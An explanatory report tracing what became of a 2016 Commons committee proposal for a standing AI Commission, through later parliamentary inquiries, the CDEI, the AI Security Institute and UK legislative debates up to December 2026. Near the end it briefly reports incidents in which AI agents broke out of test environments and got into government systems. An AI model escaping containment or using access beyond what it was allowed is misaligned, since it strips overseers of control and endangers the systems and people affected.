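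In February 2025 the Government changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias had been one of the Committee's main concerns, and the CDEI no longer had a board to pursue the issue.

The Government also changed its position on regulation in January 2025, when it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, as reported in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Ministers decided this themselves, although the Committee had wanted a standing body to judge when such rules were needed.

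The Turing Institute has also turned towards security. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told it to focus on defence and national security and linked its longer-term funding to the change. The proposed Commission would have had no statute to protect it, and it is hard to know how it would have fared under similar pressure.

### The bodies compared

The table sets the four bodies against the design in HC 145. The CDEI column describes the Centre while it had a board.

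| | Proposed Commission | AI Council | Office for AI | CDEI, 2018 to 2023 | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent** | Yes, but no statute specified | No, ended in 2023 | No, now part of the department | Ministers planned a statute but did not deliver it | No end date, but no statute at its creation |
| **Independent of ministers** | Implied by its host, not stated | Members yes, the Council's existence no | No | Partly, through its board | No |
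| **Sets principles** | Yes | No, advised on strategy | Yes, jointly with the department in 2023 | Advised on them | No, tests and researches |
| **Advises on limits to AI** | Yes | No | On regulation of uses | On gaps in governance | Supplies evidence about dangerous capabilities |
| **Broad membership** | Yes, including the public | Experts only | Civil servants | Fairly broad, but no lay members' panel | Mainly technical staff and officials |
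| **Public dialogue** | Yes | Not a main task | Not a main task | Some, mainly research on public attitudes | Not a main task |

Most of the functions therefore existed somewhere at some point. The clearest gap is in the fourth row, because none of these bodies had the job of advising publicly on whether AI's development should have limits. The AI Security Institute collects much of the evidence such advice would need, but ministers decide what to do with it.

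### Skills and robotics

The Government published its Digital Strategy on 1 March 2017. The strategy was already overdue in April 2016, when ministers promised it for later that year in their reply on big data, and it missed that date too. It covered digital skills and announced the Hall-Pesenti review. The Government also announced a National Retraining Scheme for adults in 2017, but folded it into a wider skills fund in 2020.

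Ministers promised a RAS Leadership Council in the UK government's *Government wants UK to lead global robotics technology* (2015), but it does not seem to have been set up. In 2019 the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee was still asking for a UK robot and AI strategy by the end of 2020, according to techUK's *Coordinated strategies needed for UK to thrive with automation*.

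Funding was easier to obtain, and in November 2017 the Government put almost £45 million into four robotics research hubs, at Manchester, Birmingham, Surrey and Heriot-Watt universities, according to its announcement *Funding for 84 million for artificial intelligence and robotics research*. The hubs would develop robots for space, deep mining, nuclear sites and other dangerous places. They were part of a wider programme that ran until 2022 and, according to the public research funder UKRI, awarded £112 million to over 200 organisations. Walport and Rothwell had singled out two challenge areas in October 2016, hazardous environments and health and social care. The programme looks much more like their advice than like the single national institute or Catapult that the Committee had requested.

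The Robotics Growth Partnership, a group from industry and academia, eventually set out a ten-year plan in the UK government's *Smart Machines Strategy 2035*. In *Response to the Smart Machines Strategy 2035*, Vallance replied for the Government that the UK had more than 2,300 robotics companies and referred to the forthcoming Industrial Strategy. In March 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords about £52 million for Robotics Adoption Hubs, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The hubs are meant to get more businesses using robots, since low uptake was the weakness that Wilson of ABB had described to the Committee in 2016.

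## What did later parliamentary inquiries say about the proposal and its successors?

Parliamentary committees examined AI repeatedly after 2016, but they said much more about the bodies ministers set up than about the proposed Commission. Until 2023 they also broadly agreed with HC 145 that a general AI law would be premature.

### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords set up a temporary Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in June 2017, which published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. The report lists HC 145 among the recent reports that the peers had tried to build on. Paragraph 33 sums up the 2016 recommendation in one sentence, leaving out the Turing Institute and the advice on limits to AI's progression. It does not mention that the Commission still didn't exist eighteen months after the Commons committee had asked for it.

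They did hear a reason for keeping such a body out of the Turing Institute. Hancock told them that ministers saw the institute as "the champion of artificial intelligence research" and did not want the same organisation to do the thinking on ethics. Ministers wanted the institute to be free to take sponsorship from industry and develop AI for companies. Hancock was explaining the Government's new bodies, but the objection also applies to the 2016 proposal. Ministers may not have had it in mind in January 2017, when the institute was not yet the national centre for AI research.

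Other witnesses doubted whether the institute was ready even for its research role. Pesenti, who had recommended it, said the main attraction was Turing's name and that people in industry were sceptical about what it delivered. David Barber, a fellow at the institute, said it could not easily do more on AI with the money it had. The peers welcomed the new role but asked the Government to check the institute's funding and its reliance on seconded staff.

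Hancock said the CDEI would not be a regulator, yet he cited the fertility regulator as an example of the approach he wanted. The peers noticed this tension and warned the Government not to create a regulator inadvertently, since ministers also planned to give the CDEI a statutory basis, which might make it resemble one. They added that the plans could serve as a blueprint if the country ever needed an AI regulator. Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired the inquiry, recalled in 2026 that it had recommended the Warnock model, though the peers were more cautious about the CDEI than his recollection suggests.

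The Centre's remit, as Hancock described it, was also broader than the proposed Commission's. It would develop an ethical framework, recommend policy changes and publicly advocate for the technology's benefits. That advocacy may make it awkward for the Centre to recommend restraint. Hancock worried about giving the Centre so much to do that it would be trying to "boil the ocean".

Before ministers announced the new organisations, one witness, Nicola Perrin, described a "proliferation" of proposed bodies and asked the peers for clarity "rather than suggesting yet another new body". The peers largely took this advice. They asked the Government to say which minister was responsible for AI policy and where people should take complaints. They also wanted the Office for AI to coordinate the other bodies and report to Parliament every year. They declined to recommend a permanent parliamentary committee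 on AI, which another witness had suggested.

### Why the peers opposed a general AI law

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It thought that regulators who already knew their own sectors, such as finance or communications, were best placed to decide what rules AI needed there. The Commons committee had taken a similar view in 2016, but its reason was that the field was too young. If the Lords committee was right, a general law might still be a mistake once the technology has matured.

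Several witnesses had made this point. Professor Chris Reed thought it was impossible to write one set of rules for every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey said companies might stop calling their products AI to escape the rules. However, the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted an independent body to scrutinise algorithms, and the research group ORBIT wanted a regulator that could enforce standards. But the Open Rights Group said a new regulator might overlap with many existing ones. The peers also complained that few witnesses had explained which specific rules they wanted.

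The peers did produce some principles, which had been one of the proposed Commission's main tasks. They suggested five:

1. People should develop AI for the common good.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use it to diminish people's data rights or privacy.
4. Everyone should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

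They wanted the CDEI to turn these into a code that companies and public bodies could sign. An outside organisation, perhaps the CDEI itself, would check whether signatories complied and might withdraw its approval if they didn't. The code would be voluntary at first but could become the basis for a law.

The fifth principle is the closest the peers came to addressing limits on AI. They judged that the real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines, and said little about more distant dangers.

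### The Government's reply and the 2018 debate

The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy published the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* in June 2018. Ministers disagreed with the peers most clearly over transparency. The peers had said that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of deep neural networks. The Government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deter development, and that transparency might be "prohibitively difficult" for deep learning.

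The peers had also wanted industry to agree on a way to tell people when AI was making important decisions about them. Ministers said they would raise this with the AI Council, which did not yet have any members, and that individual businesses could decide for themselves in the meantime. Ministers had also passed a question from Parliament to somebody else in January 2017.

The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018. According to Hansard (2018), Clement-Jones called the Government's response to the 74 recommendations "a mixed scorecard". He welcomed the CDEI's first two studies, on bias and on microtargeting, but asked whether it would have enough resources and whether it would ever deliver a national ethical framework. He stressed that the peers had not asked for a new AI regulator.

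Clement-Jones and his fellow committee member Lord Hollick were worried about DeepMind, whose health business Google was absorbing. Hollick said DeepMind had told the peers that Google had promised to keep the business within DeepMind and in London. DeepMind was also closing the independent panel that reviewed this work. The case illustrates the weakness of voluntary oversight, since the company that sets up a panel can close it.

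Lord Holmes of Richmond, another member, said that Warnock's work on reproductive technology had succeeded because "the public were engaged", and warned that without such engagement AI could meet the same opposition as genetically modified crops. Jennings had told the Committee much the same in 2016. Neither Clement-Jones nor Holmes mentioned the proposed Commission in his speech.

### Algorithms and robots

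The Committee returned to the proposal in its May 2018 report, *Algorithms in decision-making*. Its complaint in that report about the academies' review meant that, in the Committee's view, no one had yet taken on part of the work it had wanted the Commission to do.

In September 2019, the House of Commons Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee called for a UK Robot and AI Strategy by the end of 2020, which was close to the request on robotics in HC 145 three years earlier. In its reply, which appears in that committee's *Automation and the future of work* (2020), the Government said that a single strategy for automating workplaces would not necessarily be the best approach, because the technologies differed too much between industries. It added that it had committed £447 million to projects on robotics and autonomous systems since 2014.

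They also pointed to the new Robotics Growth Partnership. It had one chair from industry and one from academia, and senior officials from the business department and UKRI sponsored it. It closely resembled the RAS Leadership Council that ministers had promised in 2015, but came about five years late. One of its chairs, David Lane, had helped to write the unofficial 2014 strategy that the Committee had wanted the Government to replace. The exchange over strategy was about robots, and neither side mentioned the proposed Commission.

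### The Lords follow-up of 2020

In December 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee published *No room for complacency*, a review of progress since the 2018 inquiry. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reprints the committee's recommendations, none of which mentions the proposed Commission. The peers praised the Government for establishing "a considered range of bodies" to advise it over the long term, but they wanted better coordination. They asked for a Cabinet committee that would commission a five-year AI strategy, which would include an assessment of whether the existing bodies and their remits were sufficient.

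Ministers did not agree to the Cabinet committee. They said two departments shared responsibility for AI policy, while the Government Digital Service handled the use of AI within government, and they presented this division as a strength. The lack of a lead department had probably prompted the 2016 inquiry. By 2021 several parts of government had some responsibility for AI, but Parliament was still asking who was in charge.

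The peers also wanted the CDEI to publish national standards for ethical AI. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport replied that the Government was still considering the future functions of the Centre, which ministers had announced more than three years earlier.

The peers said that "cross-cutting" rules could not currently deal with the problems AI posed. They again preferred regulators for individual sectors, but evidently doubted that these regulators were ready. They wanted the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, to train other regulators' staff by July 2021. The Government promised only that a working group would look at what training regulators needed.

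### The Commons inquiry of 2022 to 2024

The Committee opened another inquiry into AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 the Committee became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to match a new government department. Two of its MPs, Metcalfe and Stringer, had worked on the subject in 2016. Osborne, who had given evidence then, returned as a witness.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report *The governance of artificial intelligence* (August 2023) set out twelve challenges for policymakers. HC 145 had already raised bias, privacy, unexplained decisions, liability and jobs. Newer challenges included the use of copyrighted work to train AI and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. The MPs also included the possibility that AI might threaten human life, which in 2016 had mostly come up as Stringer's "Terminator"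 question.

The MPs now stopped saying that it was too soon and asked for "a tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next session of Parliament. At a minimum, the bill would require existing regulators to have due regard to the five principles in the Government's white paper, a duty ministers had already said they might introduce. The MPs did not ask for a new regulator, because one would take too long to set up, but they thought that solving all twelve problems might require a stronger central body to coordinate existing regulators.

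The MPs argued mainly that Parliament should act before the approaching general election, because otherwise they expected no new law until late 2025. In the meantime, the European Union's AI Act might become the standard that everyone followed. The MPs thought Britain could lose influence if it waited too long, whereas techUK had warned in 2016 that premature regulation could make Britain lose its lead.

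The MPs also considered calls to pause the development of some kinds of AI until regulation caught up, and were "unconvinced that such a pause is deliverable". Their conclusions covered the idea in a few lines. The proposed Commission would have advised ministers on whether to limit AI's progression, among other questions.

The King's Speech of November 2023, which set out the Government's plans for new laws, did not include an AI bill, as WiredGov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023) records. In reply to the MPs, ministers said they wanted to learn more about the models before "rushing to legislate". Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, told the MPs in December that every government would have to legislate eventually.

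The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), came out on 28 May, during the election campaign. The MPs asked for less than they had the year before. They said the next government should "stand ready" to introduce a law if existing powers and companies' voluntary promises proved insufficient. But they wanted ministers to say in advance what would trigger a law, and to report to Parliament every quarter on whether those conditions had been met. HC 145 had called for the need for governance to be continually assessed, and the MPs now proposed giving that task to ministers, under Parliament's scrutiny.

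The committee called the £10 million the Government had announced to help regulators prepare for AI "clearly insufficient". It was also concerned by reports that companies had not given the AI Safety Institute access to new models before release. On transparency, it moved away from the Lords' 2018 position, accepting that some models would never be explainable and wanting people to test their outputs instead.

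Neither report mentions the proposed Commission in its discussion of whether to legislate. Metcalfe had written to the Turing Institute in 2016 that he was pleased it was ready to lead one.

Peers also became more willing to legislate on particular problems. According to SCL, the House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) urged the Government to settle the dispute over copyright and AI training, through legislation if necessary.

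### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, introduced in November 2023, came closest to a second attempt at creating a standing body. It was a private member's bill, meaning it did not have the Government behind it. It would have created an AI Authority to check that existing regulators were taking account of AI, look for gaps between them, monitor risks across the economy and run a long-term programme of public engagement.

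The bill would have given the Authority a statutory basis, which HC 145 never specified for the Commission. It also provided for public dialogue, as HC 145 had. But the Authority's main job was to coordinate regulators, and the bill did not give it the job of advising on how far AI should develop. It would have been a stronger body than the proposed Commission, with a somewhat narrower purpose.

The bill passed the Lords and reached the Commons but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains. Holmes introduced it again in March 2025, and it has not become law. In the Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Tarassenko suggested a commission on superintelligent AI. His suggestion was closer to the 2016 idea than the bill was, and it also included a role for the Turing Institute.

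### What became of the promised law

In January 2025, the new Labour government promised to consult on binding rules. The legislation would be "highly targeted", in words quoted by the law firm Wiggin, and would apply to only a handful of companies. SCL reported that ministers also promised to put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. An earlier government made the same promise about the CDEI in 2018 and did not keep it.

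No AI bill had followed by May 2026, when the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" According to the record published by Westminster Brief, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the Government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75% of its AI action plan. He defended regulating AI at the point of use. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, pointed out that the AI Security Institute's testing had not stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan answered that some of those images were already illegal and that conversations on further policy were continuing. He had told another MP that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers new powers over chatbots.

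Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by the autumn the Government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go. In October it tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The Committee had not requested compulsory access of this kind for its Commission.

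In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. The MPs had in mind recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. They identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers to gain access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "power to stop". This went much further than the 2016 inquiry's proposal for a commission to advise on whether AI's progression needed limits, since the MPs were now asking who would have the legal authority to impose them.

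The Government's response so far has been to seek international agreement on safeguards, using its presidency of the G20 in 2027, before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Reynolds argued that American and Chinese companies develop most of these models, so a British law could cut the country off from the newest ones. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that his rejection followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and the intelligence service MI6.

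The objection in HC 145, that the field is too young to regulate, will eventually stop applying as the field matures. Reynolds's objection may last longer, because Britain may depend on foreign models for a long time. Reynolds's objection is also hard to reconcile with the October clause, which would apply to the same foreign companies.
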